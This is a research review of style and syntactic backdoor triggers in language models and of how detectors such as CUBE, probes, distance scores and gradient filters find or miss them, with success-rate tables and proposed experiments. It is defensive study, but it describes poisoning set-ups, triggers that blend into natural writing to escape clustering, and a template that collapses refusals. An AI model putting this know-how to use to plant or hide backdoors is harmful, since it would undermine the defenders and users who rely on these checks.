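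If the model was clean, rewriting alone caused the collapse. If it had the kind of style backdoor that the paper studies, the attacker caused the collapse by training the model to map every triggered text onto the same vector. A backdoor seems somewhat more likely, since biblical versions of different texts should still differ in content, and 0.99 is also the figure for inserted triggers in the backdoored BERT. Zhao and colleagues don't identify the model, so their plot shows that biblical rewrites can be easy to spot, but not that training on poisoned data makes them so.

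### When the tool's fingerprint is the trigger

A paraphrase trigger can't be separated from the rewriting tool, even in principle, because the attacker uses the patterns the tool leaves in the text as the trigger. The remaining question is whether the model only represents those patterns, as any language model might, or has also learned to link them to a label.

A rewriting tool can leave a fingerprint without making mistakes. Li and colleagues asked ChatGPT to keep each text's sentiment and approximate length but to express it very differently. On SST-2, the rewritten reviews had 0.21 grammar errors each and a perplexity of 77, compared with 3.76 and 235 for the originals. ChatGPT's text therefore stands out as unusually tidy and predictable. It can also contain odd wording that a grammar checker doesn't count. In one product review, a cheap ring that turned the buyer's finger green became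 one that gave the buyer's "digit" a "green hue".

Other rewriting tools leave more obvious traces. Li and colleagues also used BART, a model trained to summarise news, and their sample of its output is close to gibberish: "It was not to be. Not like it was." On SST-2, BART's rewrites gave the same ASR as ChatGPT's, about 90%, but reduced clean accuracy less. It fell from 91.9% without poison to 90.1% with BART and 86.4% with ChatGPT, probably because BERT could tell BART's text from human reviews more reliably and so made fewer mistakes on the human ones.

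This evidence about separability is only indirect, because Li and colleagues measured perplexity, grammar, similarity and sentence structure, which are properties of the text rather than of the model's representations. Still, their results suggest that ChatGPT leaves only a faint trace in short texts. On SST-2, poisoning lowered clean accuracy, and further fine-tuning on clean reviews cut the ChatGPT trigger's ASR from 90% to 56%, while the syntactic trigger's ASR fell only from 98% to 82%. On Yelp reviews, which are about seven times as long, poisoning with ChatGPT lowered clean accuracy by only 0.6 points, and the ASR was still 97% after clean fine-tuning.

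The closest thing to a clustering result for a paraphrase trigger is the last row of the AG's News table, where GPT-3.5 rewrote the articles in no named style. CUBE roughly halved the ASR, from 96% to 45%, so some of the rewrites must have clustered separately from the human-written articles in the same class. But we can't tell from the ASR how many did, and the test didn't include a clean model to show whether they would have done so without the backdoor.

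### An experiment that would separate the explanations

An experimenter could test all three explanations by varying the text and the label independently. They would make three copies of the training data and alter some examples in each. In the first copy, those examples would be rewritten but keep their true labels. In the second, they would keep their original text but get flipped labels, and in the third, both the text and the labels would change. A separate "suspect" model would train on each copy, and a clean model would train on the original data.

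The experimenter would then measure how far each altered group lies from unaltered texts with the same assigned label, in both the suspect model and the clean one. The labels have to match because flipping a review's label changes which reviews it should resemble, but doesn't change its representation in the clean model, which depends only on the text.

An experimenter can isolate the rewriting tool's effect by rewriting equal numbers of positive and negative reviews and keeping their true labels, because the model then has no link between rewriting and label to learn. If the experimenter rewrites only positive reviews, as in a clean-label attack, the rewriting still predicts "positive" and the model can learn that link.

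The table shows where each explanation, taken alone, predicts that the altered group will stand apart:

| Altered group | Learned link | Wrong label | Rewriting tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text, true label | neither model | neither model | neither model |
| Original text, flipped label | neither model | both models | neither model |
| Rewritten text from both classes, true labels | neither model | neither model | both models |
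| Rewritten text from the target class only, true label | suspect model only | neither model | both models |
| Rewritten text from other classes, flipped label | suspect model only | both models | both models |

The last row, ordinary dirty-label poison, is the least informative to test in the suspect model alone, because all three explanations predict the same result. The third row is the most useful control, because a detector that flags rewritten reviews from both classes when all their labels are true is responding to the rewriting.

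More than one explanation is probably partly right, so the sizes of the effects matter. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 80% for dirty-label rewrites in the clean model and 95% in the suspect one. The learned link can account for the rise of 15 points, but not for the 80%. Some of the rise might instead come from training on machine-written text of any kind, and the third row would show how much. The second row also needs care, because a model trained for long enough may memorise the flipped labels, which would shrink the gap.

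The experimenter could also separate the trigger from the tool by poisoning a model with SCPN's opening subordinate clauses and then testing it on the same structure written by another program. If the detector works only on SCPN's sentences, it is detecting traces of SCPN rather than the syntactic structure.

### The parts that researchers have run

Several studies cover a row or a column of this design, but none includes the third row. The clean-label test by You and colleagues covers the fourth row in a suspect model, and PKAD covers the last row in a clean model. Shen and colleagues compared clean and poisoned models on the same rewritten texts, but measured only the predicted labels.

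Zhao and colleagues compared representations in clean and backdoored models, using inserted triggers. The similarity between a text and its triggered version was 0.97 in a clean BERT and 0.08 in a backdoored one. The backdoor almost certainly caused this change, but the attacker here chose the vectors for triggered text in advance. The change might be much smaller in a model that a victim trains on a poisoned dataset.

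*Measuring Impacts of Poisoning on Model Parameters and Neuron Activations* (2024) makes the same comparison for computer code. It plotted how CodeBERT, a version of BERT for program code, represents defective code with and without triggers. The triggered samples were scattered among the others in the clean model but formed distinct clusters in the poisoned one. Some separation from ordinary defective code is expected, because the poisoned model has to classify triggered code differently. But the five types of trigger formed about five clusters, when one shared cluster would have been enough for that. This is good evidence of a learned trace in code, though it comes from plots, which can exaggerate how separate groups are.

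*Setting the Trap* (2023) found that a probe on the lower layers of RoBERTa learned the poisoned examples within about 300 training steps, for both word and style triggers. The probe did much worse on clean reviews, because positive and negative reviews still overlap in those layers. The paper attributes this difference to lower layers mainly encoding surface features such as phrasing and syntax. If that is right, the style would probably be readable in a clean model too.

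This can be consistent with Hu and colleagues' finding that their distance score worked better in BERT's deeper layers, because a trigger can be decodable without being anomalous. The lower layers may register the style in any model, and training on poisoned data may enlarge the difference in deeper layers.

Some of the models needed for a better comparison may already exist. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained about 800 backdoored language models and, for every configuration, a matched clean control that saw the same training data without the poisoned examples. One of their triggers is a prompt rewritten in Gen-Z language. They test whether a defender can recover the trigger, not whether triggered prompts stand apart in the representations, but they are releasing the models, so someone else could measure that. Filling in the third row would still require training a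 model on Gen-Z prompts with normal answers.

### Harmless rewriting and well-written triggers

If a detector mainly responds to rewriting, it will also flag text that people have translated, summarised or polished with a machine for ordinary reasons. This matters most when screening inputs to a deployed model, where the false alarms would fall repeatedly on people who rely on such tools. (People who naturally write in the trigger's style raise a separate problem.)

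A detector that depends on a rewriting tool's mistakes could also miss the same trigger in better-written text. On AG's News, CUBE removed more of the effect of GPT-3.5's biblical English than of SCPN's clumsier sentences, so fluency alone doesn't hide a trigger. But almost all the evidence on syntactic triggers comes from SCPN, so we don't know how well detectors would work on well-written sentences with the same structure.

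A defender with a suspect dataset can do a rough version of the experiment by first checking whether the suspicious cluster also appears in a model that has never trained on the data. If it does, the backdoor isn't needed to explain the cluster, and the defender can then look at the labels. In a dataset with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, harmless machine editing should usually affect both about equally. If 650 of 692 machine-written reviews are labelled "positive", the defender has good reason to remove them. The cause may be innocent, such as a website that translates only its favourable reviews, but a model trained on that data could still learn to associate machine-written text with "positive", as an attacker would want.

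## When does a trigger disappear into natural variation in writing?

A trigger is easiest to detect when it almost never occurs in ordinary writing. The more often it appears in clean text, the harder it is to catch poisoned examples without also flagging clean ones. This overlap also makes the trigger harder for the model to learn, but the attack can still work when the overlap is large.

### Common and rare sentence structures

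In *Hidden Killer*, Qi and colleagues used an opening subordinate clause as the trigger because it was the rarest of their candidate structures in the training data. To test that choice, they also poisoned BERT with five other structures. The counts below are out of SST-2's 6,920 training sentences.

| Structure | Natural frequency | Natural sentences | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
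| Noun phrase, then verb phrase | 32.16% | about 2,225 | 88.90% | 86.64% |
| Noun phrase alone | 17.20% | about 1,190 | 94.23% | 89.72% |
| Two clauses joined by a comma and a conjunction | 5.60% | about 388 | 95.01% | 90.15% |
| Subordinate clause alone | 1.40% | about 97 | 95.37% | 89.23% |
| Question opening with a word like "why" | 0.02% | about 1 | 95.80% | 89.82% |
| Opening subordinate clause, then a main clause | 0.01% | about 1 | 96.94% | 90.35% |

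Using the most common structure as the trigger lowers ASR by 8 points, a real drop that still leaves the attack mostly effective. The differences among the middle four rows are small enough to be noise, since the validation set has only 872 reviews.

At a poisoning rate of 10%, the training data would contain 692 poisoned sentences. About one natural sentence would share their structure if the trigger were the rarest structure in the table, compared with about 2,225 if it were the most common. Most published detection tests use the rarest structure, which makes the poisoned sentences easier to detect.

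It is a little surprising that the most common structure works at all as a trigger. If half the natural sentences with that structure are positive, adding 692 poisoned ones raises the share labelled positive to only about 62%. Even at the 20% poisoning rate in Qi and colleagues' main BERT test, the share is 69%.

A likely explanation is that the model relied mostly on something narrower than the structure, such as other marks of SCPN's rewriting. A model that responded to the structure alone would also misclassify natural negative reviews that have it as positive. Those are about 16% of all reviews, so clean accuracy should fall by more than 10 points, but it is only 3.7 points lower than with the rarest structure. If the model did rely on something narrower, even the first row isn't a true test of a trigger that ordinary writers share.

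### How overlap weakens each kind of trace

Qi and colleagues didn't measure detection for the other structures, but we can calculate how overlap with clean text would affect a detector that uses only the structure. Let f be the share of clean texts that have the structure.

If a probe is trained on equal numbers of triggered and clean texts, its best strategy is to label every text with the structure as triggered. This correctly classifies all the triggered texts but misclassifies the fraction f of clean texts that also have the structure, so the probe's accuracy is 1 − f/2. That is almost 100% for the opening subordinate clause and 84% for the most common structure.

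For a distance score, suppose one coordinate is 1 if a text has the structure and 0 if it doesn't. Clean texts have a mean of f and a variance of f(1 − f) on that coordinate, so a triggered text has a Mahalanobis distance of

M = (1 − f)² / (f(1 − f)) = (1 − f) / f

M averages 1 for clean text. It is about 10,000 for the rarest structure and 2.1 for the most common. The AUROC for the most common structure is again 84%, but any threshold that catches the triggered texts also flags 32% of the clean ones, so the detector cannot catch triggered texts at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

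Clustering can fail in a worse way. Suppose the attacker rewrites 692 negative reviews in the most common sentence structure and relabels them positive, and the model's clusters follow sentence structure. One cluster in the positive class would then contain about 1,112 clean reviews and the 692 poisoned ones. No other structure could form a larger cluster, so CUBE would keep this one, including all the poisoned reviews, and discard the other 2,350 or so clean positive reviews.

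Real representations encode much more than one structure, so a detector may find some other trace of the poisoning. These figures are limits only for a trigger that differs from clean text in no other way.

### Genuine writers in the discarded clusters

CUBE keeps only the largest cluster for each label, so it can discard clean examples even when the dataset contains no poison. Dialect, legal prose or second-language English could each form a smaller cluster.

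Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bank has 100,000 customer messages labelled "urgent" or "not urgent". Of these, 90,000 are in everyday English, 5,000 in second-language English, 3,000 in legal prose and 2,000 in dialect. If each kind of writing forms its own cluster within each label, CUBE discards 10,000 genuine messages. If an attacker adds 1,000 poisoned messages and CUBE catches every one, 10 out of every 11 discarded messages are still genuine.

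The bank might not notice if accuracy on the three minority groups fell from 90% to 75%, because overall accuracy would fall by only 1.5 points. For the same reason, clean accuracy in published tests is weak reassurance. In 15 comparisons across three datasets, You and Lowd found that CUBE changed clean accuracy by less than 1 point, but an average can't show whether any loss fell on a particular group of writers.

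The same thing can happen when a detector screens incoming messages. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that 3,000 of 100,000 clean messages come from people whose normal style resembles the trigger:

| Senders | Messages | Share flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style resembles the trigger | 3,000 | 90% | 2,700 |
| Everyone else | 97,000 | 2.4% | 2,328 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5.0% | 5,028 |

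This detector meets the usual target of flagging 5% of clean text, but more than half of its false alarms come from 3% of the messages. Researchers testing a detector should therefore report false alarms separately for each kind of writing, especially the kinds most similar to the trigger.

### A dataset with more varied writing

You and Lowd's third dataset is closer to this situation. It consists of short blog posts, which the classifier sorts by the writer's age group. With 5% of the training data poisoned under the clean-label set-up, defences that worked on news items did much worse on the blogs. "Clipping" is Yi and colleagues' repair method, which pulls unusual activations back into their normal range.

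| Dataset and trigger | No defence | CUBE | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News, inserted sentence | 99.2% | 37.0% | 1.8% |
| AG's News, syntactic | 99.3% | 29.6% | 25.9% |
| AG's News, biblical style | 100% | 11.1% | 8.6% |
| Blogs, inserted sentence | 100% | 70.2% | 100% |
| Blogs, syntactic | 99.8% | 60.6% | 99.7% |
| Blogs, biblical style | 100% | 69.0% | 100% |

A plausible explanation is that the writing in clean blog posts already varies widely, so a rewritten post stands out less. Too few poisoned examples can't be the cause, because 5% of the blog data is about 3,400 examples.

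But the inserted sentence also survived, and no blogger naturally repeats the same stock phrase across posts. The difficulty of the task may matter more. The clean model was right only 55% of the time, so the three age groups probably overlap heavily in its representations, leaving a lot of variation that could hide any trigger. Ordinary error also accounts for some of the remaining ASR. If the clean model's mistakes split evenly between the two wrong labels, it would give the target label to about a fifth of posts from the other groups.

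### Clean labels and small amounts of poison

Cui and colleagues trained BERT on SST-2 with poisoning rates of 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, using clean, mixed and dirty labels. Most attacks had a success rate close to 100% once the poisoning rate reached 10%. Lower poisoning rates and clean labels both weakened the attacks.

A weak attack may leave no learned trace. With 1% clean-label poison, You and colleagues measured attack success rates of 27% for SCPN's syntactic trigger and 26% for GPT-3.5's tweet-style rewrites. Rewriting alone can produce about the same rates, so the models had probably learned little or nothing from the poison. A detector that misses this poison has failed to flag altered text, but there may have been no backdoor to detect.

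A small amount of poison is more worrying when the attack works. You et al. tested CUBE at the same 1% rate and strengthened each attack by selecting the poisoned examples that were hardest for a clean model. Each cell gives the ASR before and after CUBE. ToxiGen is a set of machine-written statements for detecting toxic language.

| Trigger | SST-2, about 69 poisoned | HSOL, about 58 poisoned | ToxiGen, about 72 poisoned |
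|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | 52% → 65% | omitted | 99% → 99% |
| Biblical, STRAP | 45% → 48% | omitted | 79% → 76% |
| Biblical, GPT-3.5 | 97% → 56% | 100% → 100% | 99% → 99% |
| Gen-Z, GPT-3.5 | 97% → 96% | 90% → 71% | 94% → 77% |
| Sports commentator, GPT-3.5 | 98% → 79% | 96% → 96% | 92% → 93% |
| No named style, GPT-3.5 | 40% → 34% | 85% → 89% | 50% → 46% |

(The table omits two HSOL results because the paper's figures for them match the SST-2 ones to the third decimal for all five older defences, which looks like a copying error.)

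CUBE mostly failed here, although it did much better on AG's News in the same study. The obvious difference is the number of examples, since 1% of AG's News is 1,080. You et al. attribute the general weakness of existing defences to clean labels, because many defences look for text that contradicts its label, but the AG's News attacks used clean labels too.

Comparing the two studies partly tests whether the number of poisoned examples matters. Both poisoned SST-2 with SCPN's syntactic trigger and defended a RoBERTa model with CUBE. CUBE didn't lower the attack success rate at all with about 69 poisoned examples, but lowered it from 81% to 22% with 346. This is fairly good evidence that CUBE needs more than a few dozen poisoned examples to work.

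The trace may still be present at 69. As with Liu and colleagues' 55 poisoned questions, the group may be too small for the clustering algorithm to count as a cluster.

### What "clean-label" means in practice

Wrong labels cast doubt on some of these comparisons. Readers in You and Lowd's study judged the sentiment of up to 20 sentences per attack, and their judgments matched the assigned labels for only 18% of the syntactic rewrites, compared with 87% for biblical style, 100% for tweets and 93% for the original reviews. This mislabeling may partly explain CUBE's success against the 346 syntactic examples.

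Language models can keep the labels correct much more reliably, so CUBE's success against You and Lowd's biblical and tweet styles is better evidence of a trace that doesn't depend on wrong labels.

### Styles close to ordinary reviews

Wencong You and colleagues note that more distinctive styles may make better triggers but may also be easier to spot as outliers. Results from You and Lowd only partly support this.

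You and Lowd's plain paraphrases best fit the idea of a trigger that disappears into natural variation. Readers rarely noticed them and the model barely learned them, which You and Lowd attribute to overlap with clean text. But GPT-3.5's paraphrases made an effective trigger on AG's News, with a fifth of the poisoning rate. Whether a paraphrase disappears into clean text therefore depends on the dataset and the paraphrasing tool, and reading a few examples isn't enough to tell.

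Film reviews are often conversational, and readers missed 76% of the rewrites in a conversational tone. The model had clearly learned this trigger, which had an ASR of 83%, but CUBE lowered the ASR to 20%. Readers missed only 45% of the rewrites with old-fashioned word choice, yet that trigger still had an ASR of 44% after CUBE. A style that readers usually miss can therefore be easier to cluster than one they notice more often.

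These cases suggest that text containing a trigger can look natural sentence by sentence but still be distinctive as a group. For example, a conversational tone is common in film reviews, but a language model may produce it more uniformly than human reviewers do. A trigger should be hardest to find when natural writers use it just as uniformly, but I know of no published test that measures this directly.

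### Shortcuts that nobody planted

A natural writing style can be mistaken for a planted trigger. It can also act like a trigger if it happens to be correlated with one output in the training data.

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studies links between sentence structure and subject area. The researchers define a structure as a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, noun. A structure is spuriously predictive of a subject if it is much more frequent in text on that subject than in the dataset as a whole.

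They first built such a link on purpose. They fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on 21,606 statements connecting pairs such as Paris and France, with a separate sentence structure for each type of fact. They then tested whether the model could still complete the pair when they changed the words or borrowed a structure from another subject. These are the accuracies for the 13-billion-parameter model:

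| Wording | Subject's own structure | Structure from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84% | 50% |

The model did as well with antonyms as with synonyms, so its answers depended little on what the sentence meant. Giving the sentence another subject's structure roughly halved accuracy. But accuracy also fell when the words were random, so structure alone wasn't enough. The paper's most striking example, in which a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", is therefore not typical of this experiment.

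The evidence from ordinary training data is weaker. On a tweet-sentiment task that OLMo-2-7B had trained on, accuracy with synonyms was 85% for "in-domain" templates and 48% for the others. But Shaib and colleagues classed a template as in-domain if the model had answered correctly with its original wording, which almost guarantees some drop on the others. In-domain accuracy was also only 46% with antonyms and 15% with random words, which looks more like reliance on particular words than on structure. Shaib and colleagues call their GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because they couldn't confirm that those models had trained on the same data.

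Accidental links can also weaken a model's refusals. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests, but only 2.5% when Shaib and colleagues put a template from a harmless reasoning dataset in front of each one. When they replaced the template's words with synonyms and kept its structure, the model refused 36%, so most of the effect seems to have come from the exact wording. This accidental trigger resembles an inserted phrase more than a syntactic trigger.

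Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched clean models for accidental triggers, which are fixed changes to the input that make a model misclassify most inputs. They found at least one in each of 56 downloaded models. For the 14 text models, adding 10 or fewer words was enough for an attack success rate above 80%. In one example, the single word "tomatoes" flipped the model's prediction for about 90% of film reviews.

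All the text triggers found in this study were words. The study lists syntactic and style triggers as possible categories but didn't construct any, since that would require training a generator to rewrite text. The closest evidence is from image models, where a fixed visual style often worked as an accidental trigger. For 20 models trained on a standard set of small images, two kinds of style change had average attack success rates of 68% and 90%. Some text classifiers may well have similar weaknesses to writing styles, but this study doesn't show it.

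### Can representations tell an accident from an attack?

Measuring a model's hidden states can't reveal whether someone planted a trigger deliberately, because training depends on the texts and their labels, not on why someone assembled them. Suppose a website translates only its favourable reviews, and an attacker deliberately builds an identical dataset. Models trained on the two datasets would be the same apart from random variation in training.

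Planted and accidental shortcuts may still differ. An attacker usually wants a trigger that is rare in clean text and predicts the target label almost perfectly, while an accidental shortcut is more likely to be common, less reliable and used by many different writers. A tight cluster of unusual texts with the same label is therefore some evidence of an attack. But this inference relies on how attackers usually behave, and the table of sentence structures shows that they don't have to behave that way.

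Tao and colleagues found that activation clustering, an older method related to CUBE, couldn't detect inputs carrying accidental triggers in image models. STRIP also failed on most of those models. They think STRIP failed because accidental triggers exploit features the model learned for its normal task, whereas a planted trigger adds something foreign. That difference could plausibly make accidental triggers leave a fainter trace. But the researchers found these triggers by searching finished models, so the triggers may not correspond to any group of training examples. A style that accompanies one label throughout a text dataset does correspond to such a group, and those examples might cluster just as planted poison does.

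Shaib and colleagues tested only their models' answers, but their synthetic data could also help measure how large a trace a harmless correlation can leave in a model's representations. Someone could train one model on the original data and another on the same facts with the sentence structures shuffled across subjects. If sentences with a given structure were separated from the rest only in the first model's representations, the size of that gap would measure the trace. A defender could then check whether the gaps in poisoned models are larger.

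For someone cleaning a dataset, whether a shortcut was planted or accidental may matter less than whether it can be removed. You et al.'s own defence, REACT, adds texts in the trigger's style with other labels and retrains the model, so that the style no longer predicts the target label. It needs captured examples of the attack, and it added eight new texts for every ten poisoned ones. For GPT-3.5's biblical style, it lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 5% on HSOL, from 100% to 38% on AG's News, and from 97% to 51% on SST-2. The improvement on SST-2 is modest, but the method should also work on accidental shortcuts, and it doesn't require the defender to delete every text written in a minority style.

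## Do the traces appear in large generative models?

Style and syntactic triggers work in large generative models, but researchers have hardly tested whether they can be detected in those models' hidden states. Most of the detailed studies use inserted words or phrases as triggers. Size alone probably doesn't erase the trace, because Hu and colleagues' distance score worked well on two models with 3 billion parameters. But those models chose from a short list of labels, and a defender has less information to use when a model writes whole answers.

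### What changes when the output is text

For a generative model, the ASR is the share of triggered prompts that produce the attacker's output, such as an advertising line or an answer to a harmful request. The training examples have no class labels, so a defender can't look for mislabeled texts or for an odd cluster within each label, as CUBE does.

Fine-tuning also tends to change less of the model. Many attacks and defences use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, the added weights are about 0.3% of the total. Most of the model's representation of a prompt therefore comes from training before the poisoning.

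That inheritance includes a lot about style and syntax, which should make these triggers easier to decode. It could also make them harder to cluster, because the model represents everything else about the prompt too. In the earlier 768-dimensional example, a probe could find a trigger that shifted a text by 4 along one direction. If biblical English also shifts a prompt by 4, but requests for recipes and requests for code lie 20 apart, a biblical recipe request is much closer to other recipe requests than to biblical requests for code, so a clustering algorithm would group the prompts by topic instead of by trigger. Fine-tuning BERT on sentiment reduces this kind of variation, but there is no obvious reason why fine-tuning a chatbot on varied requests would.

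### Six writing styles in seven models

BadStyle, the attack that Wei and colleagues published in April 2026, gives some indirect evidence that large models recognise styles without poisoning. In one test, GPT-4 had unmodified weights and a hidden instruction to add a line to its answer whenever a customer support ticket was in a given style. It added the line for 84–92% of the tickets in five of the styles, 60% of the informal tickets and none of the ordinary ones.

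Wei and colleagues tested hidden instructions on seven models: Mistral 7B, LLaMA-3.1 8B, Phi-4, two sizes of DeepSeek, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also fine-tuned four of these with LoRA at a poisoning rate of 20%, and the table averages the results over those four. "Structure" means step-by-step exposition, and Alpaca is a dataset of general requests. The extra loss directly strengthens the attacker's output, so only an attacker who runs the training can use it.

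| Trigger | ASR on Alpaca, ordinary training | ASR on Alpaca, extra loss | ASR on support tickets, extra loss | Clean tickets that set it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bible | 76% | 95% | 99% | 2% |
| Poetry | 69% | 90% | 98% | 9% |
| Shakespeare | 61% | 95% | 97% | 1% |
| Informal | 50% | 83% | 88% | 6% |
| Legal | 49% | 86% | 93% | 29% |
| Structure | 58% | 95% | 95% | 13% |
| ChatGPT paraphrase | 38% | 44% | 85% | 68% |
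| Inserted word | 96% | 97% | 96% | 3% |

The first column matters most to someone who trains their own model on a suspect dataset. It gives averages, but the results differed greatly between models. On LLaMA-3.1, ordinary training gave an ASR of 51% for biblical style and at most 11% for the other five styles. If a detector finds no trace of those five styles in LLaMA-3.1, it may be correct, because the model had barely learned them.

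The last column suggests that a trace is least likely when a backdoor fires on clean tickets about as often as on triggered ones. With the ChatGPT paraphrase trigger, DeepSeek-14B gave the attacker's output on 98.5% of triggered tickets and 97.5% of clean ones. The argument that a model must encode its trigger doesn't apply here, because the model responds to both kinds of ticket in nearly the same way. With the legal-style trigger, LLaMA-3.1 gave the attacker's output on 73.5% of clean tickets, perhaps because people already write to customer support formally. Backdoors like these might leave little difference for a detector to measure, but users would soon notice the attacker's output in ordinary answers.

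Wei and colleagues tested no defences that inspect hidden states. They measured perplexity and ran ONION, which flagged 79–83% of prompts with an inserted word but at most 11% of prompts in any of the six styles. They also ran BAIT, which searches for an output that the model produces with unusual consistency. BAIT recovered the attacker's text from 83–98% of the models with a style backdoor, depending on the style, but a countermeasure aimed at BAIT cut this to 20–35%. So a defender can sometimes find a style backdoor without identifying the style, as long as the attacker wants the same words every time.

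### Different triggers, similar changes

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* has the most direct hidden-state measurement for style and syntactic triggers in generative models. It used GPT-4o to write its syntactic rewrites, a useful exception to the field's reliance on SCPN. All the backdoors in its main experiments are meant to make the model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse.

For each trigger, the study averages the change in the last token's vector, h(x\*) − h(x), over 50 prompts, where x\* is the triggered version of prompt x. It then measures the cosine similarity between the averages for pairs of triggers. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type (biblical and Shakespearean style, or two sentence structures). It was 0.6 to 0.8 between an inserted word and a style or sentence structure.

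The later layers therefore seem to reflect what the model is about to do more than which trigger caused it. Similar answers don't fully explain the result, though. A small check with 16 prompts compared two inserted triggers with an adversarial suffix that gets harmful answers without a backdoor. The answers were closely matched in meaning, but the two backdoors still resembled each other more than either resembled the suffix. The study didn't repeat this check with a style or syntactic trigger.

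The similarities are weak evidence that a defender could detect a single triggered prompt. Suppose every trigger moves a prompt by 1 in a shared direction and by 5 in a random one. Over 50 prompts, the random part of the average shrinks to 5/√50, or about 0.7, so the averages for two triggers have a cosine similarity of about 0.67. For two individual prompts, the similarity is 1/26, or about 0.04. A defender would also need the trigger to make the pairs, and the measurement includes no model without a backdoor.

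That missing baseline is a serious problem for biblical style. Models that had a different backdoor and had not been trained on a biblical trigger still failed to refuse 72–86% of harmful requests in biblical English, compared with 2–23% of the same requests in ordinary English. Planting a biblical backdoor in these models raised the rate by at most 12 points. Most of the biblical trigger's apparent success therefore doesn't come from learning that trigger, and much of the change in activations may not either. Planting an opening subordinate clause as the trigger had a clearer effect, raising the rate from 14–39% to 59–82%.

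The study's repair method gives better evidence that backdoors share internal mechanisms. The defender plants a backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to refuse requests that contain that trigger. On Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the ASR of an unknown Shakespearean backdoor from 93% to 7%, and that of a syntactic one from 78% to 2%. Training on ordinary refusals only reduced the rates to 88% and 24%. The repair barely worked when the planted backdoor had a different purpose from the unknown one, which again suggests that the shared part concerns the output.

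### A signal that language probes missed

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed map of a backdoor inside a generative model. It studies Gaperon-8B, an English and French model whose developers planted a harmless trigger during pre-training. The trigger, a three-word Latin phrase (nine tokens), makes the model continue an English text in French about 99% of the time.

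Kulumba and colleagues traced the signal by activation patching: they ran the model with and without the trigger, copied a vector from one run into the other, and measured how far the output shifted. The signal passes through the model's 32 layers in three stages:

1. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information from the trigger's tokens into the vector of the last token.
2. The signal stays in that vector through the middle layers.
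3. The last layer turns it into a preference for French words.

The middle stage is the important one for detection. Kulumba and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to distinguish French text from English. From about layer 17 to layer 26, the probes classified the triggered prompts as English, even though replacing the last token's vector at any layer prevents the switch to French. They conclude that the trigger's signal travels in a subspace orthogonal to the model's ordinary representation of language.

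The probes clearly failed, but it is less certain that the signal is orthogonal to the difference between French and English. Kulumba and colleagues note that this difference has no stable direction in layers 16 to 29, so there is no fixed axis to compare the signal with. They trained the probes on only 30 pairs of sentences, using vectors with 4,096 dimensions, so many different boundaries would have separated the training sentences equally well. The prompts were also in English apart from the Latin phrase, so "English" is a reasonable label for the text, even if it is wrong about the language the model will write next.

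Even so, the result suggests that a defender who checks only known directions, such as one for biblical style or for subordinate clauses, could miss a trigger. Suppose a middle layer stores style in its first coordinate, with a standard deviation of 2 in clean text, and the signal to obey the trigger in its second, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A style probe would give a triggered prompt at (0, 1) an average score. But the prompt is 10 standard deviations from the mean on the second coordinate, so its squared Mahalanobis distance, the M in DAN's formula, is 100, compared with an average of 2 for clean text. A distance score can therefore detect a signal that a probe misses because it lies in a separate subspace. Kulumba and colleagues didn't test distance scores on Gaperon.

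Detection could also depend on which tokens' vectors are examined. From layer 28 onward, the signal was only in the last token's vector, so averaging the vectors of a 100-token prompt would shrink it a hundredfold. But a style is present throughout a text, so averaging might help detect a style trigger.

It is unclear how much of this applies to style triggers. Kulumba and colleagues caution against generalising from one fixed phrase in one model, and their results for a second trigger, which switches the output to German, were too noisy to use. A prompt with a style trigger is written in that style, so a style probe would probably respond to it in any model, backdoored or not. The probe could still miss the separate signal that activates the backdoor behaviour.

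### Where the trigger joins ordinary processing

A companion study, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026), shows that the Gaperon trigger works partly through attention heads the model also uses for ordinary language processing. The study compared the ten heads that contribute most to the trigger's effect with the ten that contribute most to the choice of output language in normal text. Across three model sizes and two triggers, the lists shared three to six heads, far more than expected by chance. In the 8B model, the clearest shared heads for French are in layers 27 and 30, which fits a trigger signal that stays separate from ordinary language processing until near the end.

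Lasnier and colleagues infer that detectors that look for unusual activations may miss some backdoors. That is plausible for the late layers, but they didn't test such a detector, and a familiar component can still have an unusual activation.

The signal is also readable in the middle of the model if the defender already knows the trigger. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They ranked the features by how well they separated triggered prompts from ordinary text and translation requests. In the 8B model, the best feature for the French trigger had an F1 of 0.95 at layer 15 but only 0.30 at layer 26. These scores rose to 1.00 and 0.87 when triggered examples made up about 1% of the autoencoder's training data instead of 0.02%. A defender who doesn't know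 the trigger couldn't add those examples or rank the features this way.

Antoun and colleagues also found many features of the attention and feed-forward components that responded reliably to the trigger, but removing them rarely stopped the switch to French. Removing features of the residual stream, which carries the sum of these components' outputs from layer to layer, worked better. Sparse features therefore call for the same caution as probes, because a feature can detect the trigger without controlling the output.

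### Gradients and the attacker's fixed sentence

Published results for dataset filters look much better, but the filters may be detecting the attacker's output instead of the trigger. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) presents a filter called GraCeFul. It computes a gradient for each training example, which is the change the example would make to the model's output weights. It then compresses the gradients with a frequency transform, sorts them into two clusters and discards the examples in the smaller one.

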